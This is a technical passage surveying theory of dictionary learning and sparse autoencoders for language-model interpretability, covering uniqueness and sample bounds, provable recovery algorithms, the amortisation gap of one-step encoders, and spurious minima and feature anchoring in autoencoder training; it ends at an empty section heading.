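With 4,096 atoms, 40 active per sample and 512 million samples, each atom is active about five million times on average. Even if the noise has the same magnitude as a typical feature's activation, the error in each atom is only about 0.0004. So a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason that a sparse autoencoder gets the atoms for common features wrong. It may matter for rare features, because an atom that is active only 100 times would have an error of about 0.1 under the same assumptions.

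### Low loss with the wrong atoms

A common test of a learned dictionary is whether it reconstructs new data well. Generalisation bounds, including one that Gribonval and colleagues proved in 2013, limit how far the average training loss can be from the expected loss on new samples. Schnass notes that such bounds support the use of dictionary learning for tasks like compression, but don't guarantee that an efficient algorithm will recover a good dictionary.

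The usual proof covers the space of dictionaries with a fine mesh and checks that the training loss is close to the expected loss at every point. An $n\times m$ dictionary has $nm$ entries, so for a bounded loss the gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{nm\log N}{N}}.$$

For the autoencoder above, this is about 0.35 of the loss's range if we ignore constants. The actual gap is probably much smaller, but even a gap of zero would be no evidence that the atoms are correct, because the bound compares two losses of the same dictionary rather than comparing that dictionary with the true one.

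Reconstruction error is also not very sensitive to small errors in the atoms. If one feature is active and its learned atom is 10° off, the best coefficient still captures 97% of the sample's squared length. When several atoms are active, they can partly correct one another's errors, so the reconstruction may be better still.

In some cases the loss doesn't reveal the error. The 110-atom dictionary for the grid is missing ten true atoms, yet it perfectly reconstructs any new samples from the same rows and columns, with no more active atoms than the true dictionary. The difference shows up only if the new data contain other combinations of atoms. For example, if a sample combines a diagonal atom with nine surviving atoms from other rows and columns, the true dictionary needs ten atoms to reconstruct it, while the learned one generally needs eleven.

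## Algorithms that provably recover the dictionary

The usual way to fit a dictionary is alternating minimisation. The algorithm starts from a guess at the dictionary, finds the codes by ordinary sparse coding, then holds the codes fixed and updates the dictionary by solving a least-squares problem, and repeats. K-SVD and the method of optimal directions are popular versions, and they often work. But a poor first dictionary gives poor codes, which can lead to another poor dictionary, so it is hard to prove much about these methods.

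Since 2012, theorists have found algorithms that avoid this circle by extracting useful information from the data before they have either the atoms or the codes, but their proofs assume a lot of randomness. Most use roughly the same model, in which the support is a random set of $k$ atoms and the active coefficients are independent, equally likely to be positive or negative, and between 1 and some constant in absolute value.

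### Sparse rows in a square dictionary

*Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) gave the first efficient algorithm that provably recovers the dictionary. Its guarantee covers noiseless data from a square, invertible dictionary.

The $N$ samples form the columns of a matrix $Y=AX$, and row $i$ of $X$ contains the coefficient of feature $i$ in every sample. Because $A$ is invertible, the rows of $Y$ and the rows of $X$ span the same space, so every row of $X$ equals $w^\top Y$ for some vector $w$. With random supports, the rows of $X$ are the sparsest vectors in that space. For example, if each feature is active in 10% of samples, a linear combination of two rows is nonzero in about 19% of them.

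Spielman and colleagues use this to prove that order $n\log n$ random samples determine the dictionary. More precisely, any dictionary that also fits the samples, and whose most-used atom appears in no more of them than the true dictionary's most-used atom, must be the true dictionary, up to order and scale. For very sparse codes, the number of samples can't be reduced by more than a constant factor, because every atom has to appear at least once. For $n=768$, $n\log n$ is about 5,100.

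To find the rows efficiently, the algorithm replaces the number of nonzeros with the $L_1$ norm and solves many linear programmes:

1. Pick two samples at random and let $r$ be their sum.
2. Minimise $\|w^\top Y\|_1$ subject to $r^\top w=1$, and save $w^\top Y$ as a candidate row.
3. Repeat with other pairs.
4. Go through the candidates from sparsest to densest, keeping each one that is linearly independent of those already kept, until there are $n$. These are the rows of $X$, and $A$ follows by least squares.

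The constraint excludes the trivial solution $w=0$ and also favours one feature. Let $z=A^\top w$, so that $w^\top Y=z^\top X$, and let $b=A^{-1}r$, the sum of the two samples' codes. The constraint becomes $b^\top z=1$. When the rows of $X$ rarely overlap, $\|z^\top X\|_1$ is roughly proportional to $\|z\|_1$, so the minimising $z$ puts all its weight on the entry where $b$ is largest in magnitude. If the two samples share exactly one feature, with the same sign, that entry usually corresponds to the shared feature.

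An earlier method by Gottlieb and Neylon used coordinate vectors for $r$ instead of samples. It fails on some simple dictionaries, such as a Hadamard matrix (perpendicular columns whose entries are all equal in absolute value), because the entries of $b$ then all have the same magnitude.

The guarantee holds for $k$ up to order $\sqrt n$ and needs order $n^2\log^2n$ samples, about 26 million for $n=768$ with the constant set to one. Spielman and colleagues also proved that the single-sample version of the method fails once $k$ exceeds order $\sqrt{n\log n}$, because spreading the weight over all the active entries of $b$ then gives a lower objective than the correct solution. The correct solution's objective is about $kN/(n\sqrt{\log n})$, while the spread-out solution's is about $N/\sqrt n$, because contributions with random signs partly cancel.

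In simulations, the method succeeded with far fewer samples than the sample bound suggests. The simulations used random dictionaries with $n$ between 10 and 60, up to $k=10$ active features, and $5n\log n$ samples. At $n=60$ this is about 1,200 samples, whereas $n^2\log^2n$ is about 60,000. A variant of the algorithm solved almost every case except those with $n=10$ and $k\ge6$. K-SVD sometimes got stuck at a wrong solution even on fairly sparse problems, and even when the best of five runs was kept.

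Sun, Qu and Wright later exceeded the square-root limit. They also search for sparse vectors in the row space, but restrict $w$ to a sphere instead of a plane. This makes the problem nonconvex, but with enough random data it has no bad local minima, so an optimiser that can leave saddle points will find a row. Novikov and White (2022), in *Dictionary Learning for the Almost-Linear Sparsity Regime*, say this method handles $k$ proportional to $n$ but needs more than $n^8$ samples.

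None of this applies under superposition. Isolating feature $j$ requires $w$ to be perpendicular to every other atom, which is normally impossible in an overcomplete dictionary because the other atoms already span the whole space.

### Communities in a graph of samples

Arora, Ge and Moitra (2014), in *New Algorithms for Learning Incoherent and Overcomplete Dictionaries*, handle overcomplete dictionaries by first finding, for each atom, all the samples that use it. Suppose the coefficients are $\pm1$. If two samples share one atom, it contributes $+1$ or $-1$ to their inner product. The other pairs of atoms contribute small terms with random signs, which mostly cancel if $k$ is small enough. The algorithm uses this as a test:

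1. Build a graph whose points are the samples, and join two samples if their inner product exceeds $\tfrac12$ in absolute value.
2. Pick a joined pair. For each other sample, count how many samples are joined to all three.
3. If this count is at least $Nk/(10m)$, put the third sample in the same community as the pair.
4. Repeat with many pairs, and delete any community whose starting pair also lies in a strictly smaller one.

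The count in step 2 matters because a sample can share one atom with the second sample and a different atom with the third. If all three have an atom in common, about a fraction $k/m$ of all samples also use that atom, and most of those are joined to all three. If the three have no atom in common, far fewer samples are joined to all of them. Step 4 removes the overly large communities produced by pairs that share two atoms. Each sample ends up in $k$ communities, one per active feature, so clustering methods that assign each point to one cluster wouldn't work.

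Once the communities are known, the atoms are easy to find. Two samples that share only atom $i$ have a positive inner product if their coefficients on it have the same sign, and a negative one otherwise. The algorithm uses this to select samples whose coefficients on atom $i$ have the same sign, and averages them. The other atoms appear with either sign equally often, so they cancel and leave a multiple of $a_i$. Alternatively, one can take the direction in which the community's samples vary most, which is close to what K-SVD does with its estimate of the community.

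The theorem allows $k$ up to $c/(\mu\log n)$, where $\mu$ is the mutual coherence and $c$ is a constant. This is only a logarithmic factor stricter than the coherence condition for a known dictionary. $k$ must also be below order $m^{2/5}$, though a stronger assumption on the supports relaxes this limit to nearly $\sqrt m$. The supports can deviate from perfect randomness as long as small groups of atoms don't occur together much more often than chance would suggest.

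Finding the communities takes on the order of $(m^2/k^2)\log m$ samples, and refining the atoms takes on the order of $mk^2\log m$. For $m=4096$ and $k=28$, with constants set to one, these are about 180,000 and 27 million samples. The running time grows as $N^2n$ because the algorithm compares every pair of samples.

The square root comes from the inner product of two samples with no atom in common, which has a standard deviation of about $k/\sqrt n$ when the atoms are random. In $n=768$ dimensions with $k=40$, this is 1.44, which is larger than the contribution of 1 from a shared atom, and the test would join about 73% of unrelated pairs. At $k=5$ it would join only 0.6% of them, but only about 0.6% of pairs share an atom, so about half the connections would still be false. At $k=3$ false connections almost disappear.

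Without the random signs, the interference terms could all add up, and the test would be safe only if $k^2\mu<\tfrac12$. Arora and colleagues have a version of the theorem that doesn't require positive and negative coefficients to balance, but it allows $k$ only up to about $n^{1/4}$ (about 5 for $n=768$) and leaves an error in each atom that more data doesn't remove.

### Thresholding and gradient steps

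In 2015 Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra analysed a method that looks much more like training a neural network. It keeps a current dictionary $\hat A$ and repeats two steps:

$$c=\mathrm{threshold}(\hat A^\top y),\qquad \hat A\leftarrow\hat A+\tau\,\mathbb E\big[(y-\hat Ac)\,c^\top\big].$$

The algorithm first takes the inner product of the sample with each current atom and sets the small products to zero, which gives $c$, its estimate of the code. It then moves the atoms a short distance, set by $\tau$, in the direction that most reduces the squared reconstruction error with $c$ held fixed.

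Suppose the estimated code happened to be exactly right, so $c=x$. The change to atom $i$ would then be

$$\tau\sum_j\mathbb E[x_ix_j]\,(a_j-\hat a_j)=\tau\,\mathbb E[x_i^2]\,(a_i-\hat a_i),$$

because independent coefficients with random signs make $\mathbb E[x_ix_j]$ zero when $i\ne j$. Each atom would move straight towards its true position. In reality the code is only approximately right, and the proof has to show that its errors are too small to spoil this.

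That requires a dictionary that is already fairly accurate, so the method needs a good initialisation. It picks two samples $u$ and $v$ and computes

$$B=\mathbb E\big[\langle y,u\rangle\langle y,v\rangle\,yy^\top\big].$$

If $u$ and $v$ share exactly one atom, the samples that also contain that atom tend to dominate the average, and the leading eigenvector of $B$ is close to the atom. For a bad choice of $u$ and $v$, $B$ has no single dominant direction, and the algorithm discards the pair. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan (2018), in *Towards Learning Sparsely Used Dictionaries with Arbitrary Supports*, put the sparsity limit of this approach at about $\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithms.

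The method closely resembles how Cunningham and colleagues train their sparse autoencoder, whose encoder is the transpose of its decoder. But autoencoder training normally has no comparable initialisation. It also sends gradients through the encoder and produces nonnegative codes.

The thresholding step is difficult at the size of the running example, even when the true dictionary is known. Suppose the dictionary has 4,096 random atoms in 768 dimensions, and 40 of them are active with coefficients of $\pm1$. An inactive atom's inner product with the sample then has a standard deviation of about 0.23. A threshold of 0.5 would keep nearly all 40 active atoms, but also about 115 inactive ones. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would leave only about 2 inactive atoms, but lose about 8 active ones.

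### Fourth moments and sum-of-squares

Comparing individual pairs of samples stops working near $\sqrt n$ because each inner product is too noisy, but averages over the whole dataset can still contain a clear signal.

The covariance of the data isn't enough. If the atoms cover all directions evenly, the average of $\langle y,u\rangle^2$ is $k/n$ for every unit vector $u$, whether or not $u$ is an atom. The fourth moment does distinguish them. With random supports and coefficients of $\pm1$, it is approximately

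$$\mathbb E\langle y,u\rangle^4\approx\frac km\sum_i\langle a_i,u\rangle^4+3\Big(\frac km\Big)^2\sum_{i\neq j}\langle a_i,u\rangle^2\langle a_j,u\rangle^2.$$

The first sum is much larger when $u$ is an atom than when it has small inner products with many atoms. For 4,096 evenly spread atoms in 768 dimensions with 40 active, the whole expression is roughly twice as large along an atom as along a random direction.

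Barak, Kelner and Steurer therefore treat dictionary learning as tensor decomposition. The tensor is an array of moments like these, and the task is to write it as a sum of one term per atom. The moments are noisy, and maximising a degree-four polynomial is hard in general. They use the sum-of-squares method, which replaces the polynomial problem with a convex one. It treats products of the unknown coordinates as new variables and imposes constraints that the products of any actual solution would satisfy. Using higher-degree products gives a tighter approximation but takes more computation.

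According to Novikov and White's summary, this method handles nearly linear sparsity, with $k$ up to $n^{1-\gamma}$ for any fixed $\gamma>0$. It runs in polynomial time only if the target error is fixed, and the time becomes superpolynomial as $\gamma$ approaches zero. Ma, Shi and Steurer later made the method faster, but it still needs a fixed target error to run in polynomial time. It is also impractical at the sizes in question, since for $n=768$ even the lowest level that can represent fourth moments involves a matrix with about 300,000 rows.

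### A spectral method

Novikov and White's own algorithm needs only averages, eigenvectors and projections. Like Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness proof, it finds the subspaces that supports span and then intersects them to get the atoms:

1. For each sample $y_j$, compute a weighted covariance in which sample $y_i$ has weight $\langle y_j,y_i\rangle^2$:
$$\hat\Sigma_j=\frac1N\sum_i\langle y_j,y_i\rangle^2\,y_iy_i^\top.$$
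2. Subtract the part of $\hat\Sigma_j$ that is proportional to the ordinary covariance, and take the $k$ leading eigenvectors of what remains. They span approximately the same subspace as the atoms active in $y_j$.
3. Intersect the subspaces of different samples, and save the direction whenever the intersection is approximately a line.
4. Use these rough atoms to work out which features are active in each sample, and estimate the atoms again from the samples that contain them.
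5. Work out the signs of the coefficients, correct for them, and average the samples that contain each atom.

Samples that share atoms with $y_j$ get more weight on average, so the weighted covariance is larger in the directions of those atoms. In the 768-dimensional example with $k=40$ and coefficients of $\pm1$, the expected weight is about 2.1 for an unrelated sample and 3.1 for one that shares a single atom. This difference is too small to determine whether any one pair of samples shares an atom, but it becomes clear after averaging over enough samples.

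The number of subspaces to intersect depends on the sparsity. With 4,096 atoms and 40 active, two are enough. Denser codes need more, because two supports usually share several atoms. The last step is an average, so its error falls roughly as $\sqrt{m/N}$ as the number of samples $N$ grows.

The theorem allows $k$ up to slightly less than $n/\log^6n$. Near this limit it requires about $n^4$ samples, ignoring logarithms, and a running time of order $N^2n^2$. Sparser codes need far fewer samples, roughly proportional to $n$ when $k\approx\sqrt n$. The atoms must be spread evenly, with a good restricted isometry constant, and random atoms satisfy this in high enough dimensions. The theorem also requires $m$ to exceed $n$ by a factor of more than $\log^2n$, which is about 44 atoms per dimension for $n=768$, while the running example has 5.3.

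### Partly arbitrary supports

All these methods depend on random supports to some extent. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan show how the 2015 initialisation can fail without them. If a group of atoms is nearly always active together, the matrix $B$ can have a single dominant direction along the sum of the group. The algorithm would then accept the sum as an atom.

In one model, an adversary chooses most of the supports. A small fraction $\beta$ of the samples have random supports, and the algorithm isn't told which. The adversary can see the random supports before choosing the rest, but doesn't control the coefficients, which are still independent and symmetric.

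They solve this by checking each candidate atom directly. For a unit vector $z$, they compute $|\langle z,y\rangle|$ for many samples $y$. If $z$ is an atom and the coefficients are $\pm1$, nearly all the values are close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the feature is active. If $z$ isn't close to any atom, a noticeable fraction of the values fall in between. For example, a vector halfway between two perpendicular atoms gives 0.71 whenever only one of the two is active. This test works for $k$ up to $n$ divided by a power of $\log m$.

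To generate candidates, the algorithm picks a small group of samples and averages the whole dataset, weighting each $y$ by the product of its inner products with the group. If the samples in the group have random supports and share an atom, the average has a good chance of pointing along that atom. The test rejects bad candidates. This procedure finds the most common atoms first. The algorithm then uses a linear programme to select a subset of the data in which some missing atom is common, and repeats the process.

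The full algorithm works for $k$ up to about $\sqrt n$ when most supports are arbitrary, and up to about $n^{2/3}$ when all are random. Both limits shrink as the dictionary becomes more overcomplete. The algorithm needs a number of samples polynomial in $n$, $m$, $k$ and $1/\beta$.

The test also gives a new uniqueness theorem. Suppose the coefficients are $\pm1$, the dictionary has a good enough restricted isometry constant, and every set of three atoms occurs together in a reasonable fraction of the samples. Then a polynomial number of samples determines the dictionary, even if the supports are otherwise arbitrary. This sample bound avoids the binomial coefficients in the earlier theorems for overcomplete dictionaries.

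Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that it isn't enough for every pair of atoms to occur together. A small example shows how this can fail. Let $a_1,\dots,a_4$ be the four coordinate vectors, and compare them with

$$b_1=\tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad b_2=\tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b_3=\tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad b_4=\tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1).$$

Any sample that combines exactly two of the $a$'s with coefficients $\pm1$ is also a combination of exactly two of the $b$'s with coefficients $\pm1$. For instance, $a_1+a_2=b_1+b_2$ and $a_1-a_2=b_3+b_4$. If every sample has this form, the data fit both dictionaries equally well, even when every pair of $a$'s occurs. A sample with three active atoms would distinguish the dictionaries, since $a_1+a_2+a_3$ needs all four $b$'s.

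Varying the coefficients would also resolve the ambiguity, because writing $a_1+2a_2$ also requires all four $b$'s. For more general coefficients, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan instead require each atom to occur in some samples without any given small group of other atoms.

### What the random signs do

It may seem surprising that an algorithm can tolerate almost arbitrary supports. Random signs do much of the work. Suppose we know which samples contain feature $i$ with a positive coefficient, and average them. With independent, symmetric coefficients,

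$$\mathbb E[y\mid x_i>0]=\mathbb E[x_i\mid x_i>0]\,a_i.$$

The other atoms cancel, even if they are active in all of these samples, because the signs of their coefficients are unrelated to the sign of $x_i$.

With nonnegative coefficients, the other atoms don't cancel. We can subtract the overall mean of the data, which removes their contribution if the features are active independently. It doesn't do so if they tend to occur together. Suppose features $i$ and $j$ each occur in 1% of samples, always at strength 1, but $j$ is active in half of the samples that contain $i$. If the other features are independent of $i$, the average after subtracting the mean is

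$$0.99\,a_i+0.49\,a_j.$$

If the two atoms are perpendicular, this is 26° away from $a_i$, and more data wouldn't reduce the error.

Novikov and White think the symmetry assumption is "likely essential" to their method, but point out that taking the difference $y_1-y_2$ between two samples produces a symmetric distribution, with up to twice as many active features. For nonnegative codes with independent features, this gives the signs every property the proofs need. It only partly helps if features $i$ and $j$ tend to occur together. Whenever both come from the same sample, they have the same sign in the difference, so their signs are still correlated.

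Most of the proofs also assume that active coefficients are never close to zero. Otherwise, a weakly active feature would be hard to tell from an inactive one, and both the pairwise test and the thresholding step would produce errors.

### Hardness without the assumptions

Andreas Tillmann proved in 2015 that it is NP-hard to find a dictionary that represents a given set of samples as sparsely as possible, and that even approximate solutions are hard to find. This doesn't follow directly from the NP-hardness of finding the sparsest code for a known dictionary, since one might be able to learn the atoms without solving the worst coding problems.

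These worst-case results imply that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm works on all data, so some assumptions about the data are necessary. They don't show that random supports or symmetric signs are necessary, and they don't explain the square-root limit. That limit applies to particular methods, and the sum-of-squares and spectral methods exceed it under randomness assumptions.

An algorithm can also have enough data to recover the dictionary but take too long to run. The algorithm behind Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's uniqueness theorem applies their test to every point on a fine grid covering the unit sphere. The number of points grows exponentially with $n$, so the algorithm is infeasible for $n=768$. They leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can handle nearly linear sparsity under the same conditions.

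### The limits at 768 dimensions

The table compares the guarantees, leaving out constants and most logarithms.

| Method | Dictionary | Supports | Limit on $k$ | Samples | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielman and colleagues | Square | Random | $\sqrt n$ | $n^2$ | Polynomial |
| Sun, Qu and Wright | Square | Random | $n$ | More than $n^8$ | Polynomial |
| Arora and colleagues | Overcomplete, low coherence | Nearly random | $\sqrt n$, and at most $m^{2/5}$ to $\sqrt m$ | $m^2/k^2+mk^2$ | $N^2n$ |
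| Arora, Ge, Ma and Moitra | Overcomplete, low coherence | Nearly random | $\sqrt n$ | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Barak, Kelner and Steurer | Overcomplete | Nearly random | $n^{1-\gamma}$ | Polynomial for a fixed error | Polynomial for a fixed error |
| Novikov and White | Overcomplete, evenly spread | Random | $n/\log^6n$ | Up to $n^4$ | $N^2n^2$ |
| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | Overcomplete, low coherence | Mostly arbitrary | $\sqrt n$ | Polynomial | Polynomial |
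| Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan | Overcomplete, low coherence | Random | $n^{2/3}$ | Polynomial | Polynomial |

For $n=768$, $\sqrt n$ is about 28 and $n^{2/3}$ is about 84. If "nearly linear" means $n/\log n$, that limit is about 116. An autoencoder with 40 active latents exceeds the square-root limit but is within the range of the stronger results if all the constants are one.

The logarithms matter at this size, though. Dividing $\sqrt n$ by $\log n$ gives a limit of about 4 active features. Novikov and White's limit is even lower, since $\log^6 n$ is about 86,000, which makes $n/\log^6 n$ less than 0.01. With the constant set to one, their theorem would first cover $k=40$ at about five billion dimensions. The stronger results show that efficient recovery past $\sqrt n$ is possible when the dimension is large enough, but they don't guarantee it for any existing language model.

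The algorithms may work well even where their proofs don't apply. In Spielman and colleagues' simulations, the best variant recovered square dictionaries with 10 active features in 60 dimensions, which is more than $\sqrt n \approx 7.7$.

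## Sparse autoencoders as recovery algorithms

Unlike most of the provable algorithms in the previous section, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are practical for language models, but theorists have only recently begun to study when SAEs recover the true dictionary. Even when the data determine a unique dictionary, an SAE can fail because its encoder is too simple to compute the right codes or because gradient descent settles on the wrong atoms. These problems are connected, because training updates each atom using the inputs on which its latent fires.

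### What a one-step encoder can't compute

Unlike basis pursuit, an SAE uses one fixed encoder for every input. The resulting loss in code accuracy is called the amortisation gap. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proves that an encoder made of one linear map and a simple nonlinearity always has this gap when two or more features can be active at once, even if the dictionary satisfies RIP and the codes are recoverable.

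For a ReLU encoder, a short argument shows why. Let $w_i$ be the encoder weights of latent $i$ and $b_i$ its offset, and suppose the encoder is exactly right for all nonnegative codes with at most two active features. When feature $i$ is active alone at strength $s$, latent $i$ has to return $s$:

$$s\,\langle w_i,a_i\rangle+b_i=s\quad\text{for every }s>0.$$

So $\langle w_i,a_i\rangle=1$ and $b_i=0$. If feature $j$ is also active at strength $t$, latent $i$ still has to return $s$, which requires $\langle w_i,a_j\rangle=0$. This holds for every pair, so the $m\times m$ matrix $W_{\text{enc}}A$ would have to be the identity, which has rank $m$. That is impossible because the activations have only $n$ dimensions, so $W_{\text{enc}}A$ has rank at most $n<m$.

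Much the same argument applies to TopK and JumpReLU (which keeps values above a threshold), because both either pass a value on unchanged or set it to zero. It doesn't apply when $k=1$. Latent $i$ then only has to be zero when feature $j$ is active, so $\langle w_i,a_j\rangle$ can be negative, as with the three atoms at 120°.

The rank also limits how small the errors can be. If each latent reads its own feature at full strength, $W_{\text{enc}}A$ has ones on its diagonal. A matrix with trace $m$ and rank at most $n$ has squared entries that add up to at least $m^2/n$, so the root-mean-square size of the off-diagonal entries is at least

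$$\sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}},$$

which is the Welch bound again. For 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions it is 0.033. With 40 active features of strength 1 and random signs, the interference on a typical latent is then at least about 0.2, however good the encoder weights are.

An error of 0.2 doesn't necessarily change which latents are active. If the true features are strong, a threshold can remove the interference from inactive latents, and least squares can then correct the strengths.

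### Linear and nonlinear decoding

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) asked how many dimensions are necessary if a linear function has to read each feature back from the activations. This is a stronger requirement than linear representation, which says only that the activations are sums of feature directions. With nonlinear decoding, order $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough. With linear decoding to within a fixed error, the number has to grow at least as fast as

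$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac mk.$$

The factor of $k^2$ comes from worst-case interference. The largest overlap between $m$ random atoms in $n$ dimensions is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{(\log m)/n}$, and the overlaps of $k$ active features could all shift a reading in the same direction. Keeping $k\sqrt{(\log m)/n}$ below a fixed error requires $n$ to be on the order of $k^2\log m$.

For a million features with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that nonlinear decoding needs about 920 dimensions and linear decoding about 20,000. A transformer with 4,096-dimensional activations falls between the two. Both figures are calculated with the unknown constants set to one, so they are a better guide to the size of the gap than to where either limit lies. In simulations by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, nonlinear recovery needed about $2k\log(m/k)$ dimensions, which would be about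 1,840 here. The linear figure is pessimistic for typical inputs, because with random signs, 100 features of equal strength in 4,096 dimensions cause interference of only about 16% of that strength.

Linear decoding can also classify every training sample correctly and then fail when features combine in a new way. Suppose the dictionary has three atoms at 120°, the training data contain only the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3), and the task is to detect whether feature 1 is stronger than 0.5. The vector $w=(1,1/\sqrt3)$ has inner products of 1, 0 and −1 with the three atoms, so its output is $x_1$ on the first pair and $-x_3$ on the second. Since $-x_3$ is never above 0.5, thresholding the output at 0.5 gives the correct label for every training sample. On the unseen pair (1, 3), the output is $x_1-x_3$, and the same threshold misclassifies 37.5% of samples if the strengths are uniform between 0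 and 1.

Adding a ReLU doesn't help, because a latent with these weights returns the correct strength of feature 1 on all the training data but makes the same error on the new pair. A solver that is given the atoms and computes each code from scratch recovers the correct codes for all three pairs, since nonnegative codes with two active features are unique for this dictionary.

### The shape of the training loss

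Training has to find the atoms as well as the encoder. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the loss of SAEs and two of their relatives. These are transcoders, which predict the output of part of a network from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct activations from several sources together. They assume that features are nonnegative, independent and extremely rare, so that inputs with two active features hardly matter. For an SAE, the reconstruction loss is then approximately

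$$\sum_d M_d\,\big\|a_d-W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}a_d)\big\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function and $M_d$ depends on how often feature $d$ appears alone and how strong it is.

This is a strong assumption. With 4,096 independent features and an average of 40 active at once, fewer than one input in $10^{15}$ contains exactly one feature. The analysis is better read as a study of the simplest case than as a description of language models. Failures in this case are still informative, because features should be easy to recover when only one is active at a time.

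Tang and colleagues show that the approximate loss is piecewise biconvex. Each piece corresponds to one pattern of which latents fire for each feature. Within a piece, the code is linear in the encoder weights, so the loss is convex in the encoder when the decoder is fixed. It is also convex in the decoder when the encoder is fixed, but it isn't convex in both together.

At a partial minimum, changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot lower the loss without leaving the current piece. Tang and colleagues give an example with two equally important features, $a_1=(1,0)$ and $a_2=(0,1)$, and an autoencoder that keeps only its most active latent. Latent 1 has encoder weights $(1,1)$ and the atom $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Latent 2's encoder weights and atom are all zero.

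Either feature gives latent 1 the value 1, so the output is always $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The squared error is $\tfrac12$ for each feature and 1 in total, while the true dictionary would have no error. Changing the decoder alone can't reduce the error, because $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ is the midpoint of the two targets. Changing the encoder alone can't reduce it either, because 1 is the best coefficient on $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for both features. Latent 1 is always selected over latent 2, so latent 2 gets no gradient and stays dead.

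The general theorem shows that such points are common. Whenever an encoder can divide the features among the latents in a way that gives at least one latent several features, some partial minimum with positive loss has the same division.

However, training can sometimes escape a partial minimum. In the example, we can set both the encoder weights and the atom of latent 1 to $(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, and the loss stays at 1 for every angle from 0° to 90°. The original point corresponds to 45°, apart from scale. At 0°, latent 1 represents only feature 1 and no longer responds to feature 2. Latent 2 can then learn to represent feature 2, and the loss can fall to zero. Random variation in training could move the autoencoder from 45° to 0°, since the loss is the same at every angle between them. With an ordinary ReLU, the autoencoder can escape even faster, because a small simultaneous change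 to latent 2's encoder and decoder weights lowers the loss immediately.

Resampling is a more direct remedy that restarts dead latents in directions that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. In the example, the errors for the two features are $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so a restarted latent could point along one of these and take one feature away from latent 1. Tang and colleagues trained autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B and found that resampling after 5,000 steps gave a lower final loss. They had no true features to compare with, so the experiment shows that resampling improved optimisation but not whether it improved recovery.

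The theory also applies to feature absorption, where a general latent fails to fire on a special case because another latent has taken it over. For example, a "dog" latent might respond to every breed except border collies, which have a latent of their own. The theorem shows that if an encoder can separate several broad concepts, an encoder with this kind of exception is also possible. It doesn't show how often training produces one.

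### Zero loss without any true feature

Tang and colleagues also show that an autoencoder can reach zero loss without learning any true feature. This failure is harder to detect than a poor local solution, which would have a high loss. In a trained example with four features, the loss was close to zero but the learned directions were rotated away from all four true ones.

Such a case is easy to construct. Let the true features be $e_1$, $-e_1$, $e_2$ and $-e_2$ in the plane. Take any two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$, and let an autoencoder with four latents use $u$, $-u$, $v$ and $-v$ for both its encoder and its decoder. The first two latents together output

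$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle u,y\rangle)\,u-\mathrm{ReLU}(-\langle u,y\rangle)\,u=\langle u,y\rangle\,u,$$

and the other two output $\langle v,y\rangle\,v$. These add up to $y$, so the reconstruction is perfect for every input and every rotation.

This doesn't contradict Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem, which limits the rival dictionary to $k$ active atoms per input. The true dictionary needs one atom for each single-feature input, whereas the rotated dictionary generally needs two, so a TopK autoencoder with $k=1$ couldn't use it. An $L_1$ penalty would also favour the true atoms, since a 45° rotation raises the sum of the coefficients from 1 to $\sqrt2$. With $k=2$, though, a TopK autoencoder could reconstruct single-feature inputs equally well with either dictionary, so its objective wouldn't favour the true one. Setting $k$ too high can therefore remove the uniqueness that the correct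 $k$ would provide.

### Feature anchoring

Tang and colleagues' remedy, feature anchoring, supplies some of the answer in advance. The researcher picks a few directions $\tilde a_1,\dots,\tilde a_q$ that are already known to be meaningful and adds a penalty for moving the first $q$ latents away from them:

$$\lambda_{\text{anchor}}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\Big(\|w_i-\tilde a_i\|^2+\|d_i-\tilde a_i\|^2\Big),$$

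where $d_i$ is the atom of latent $i$.

In the example with a dead latent, anchoring latent 1 to $a_1$ leaves only $a_2$ to learn. In the rotation example, anchoring one latent to $e_1$ rules out almost every rotation of the whole set. This uniqueness comes from outside information rather than from the activations, and it may not extend beyond the anchors. For example, when exactly two of the three atoms in the plane are always active, fixing one atom does not determine the other two.

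Tang and colleagues tested this by training sparse autoencoders with 16,000 latents on synthetic data with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature was active in 1% of samples, so a sample had about ten active features on average. They counted a true feature as recovered if some latent's encoder direction was close enough to it.

| Autoencoder | Recovered without anchors | Recovered with anchors | Active latents without anchors |
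|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0% | 0% | 2,787 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0% | 1,572 |
| TopK | 84.9% | 87.6% | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 89.4% | 65 |

BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch instead of to each input. The ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders activated more than a hundred times as many latents as there were active features, so their codes weren't really sparse. The TopK results are encouraging by comparison, although a dictionary with only 1.3 features per dimension is much easier to recover than one with five. Anchoring added less than five percentage points, and part of that gain is automatic because the anchors count as recovered features.

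On image embeddings from the vision model CLIP, 30 anchors raised the recovery rate of a TopK autoencoder from 0% to 24%. The "true features" were the average embeddings of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the anchors were also class averages. Nobody knows whether class averages are atoms of CLIP's dictionary. The score also doesn't require a different latent for each class, so one anchored latent could count as a match for several similar classes. The result shows that anchoring pulls latents towards class averages, but it doesn't establish that anchoring recovers features.

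### Recovery when features appear one at a time

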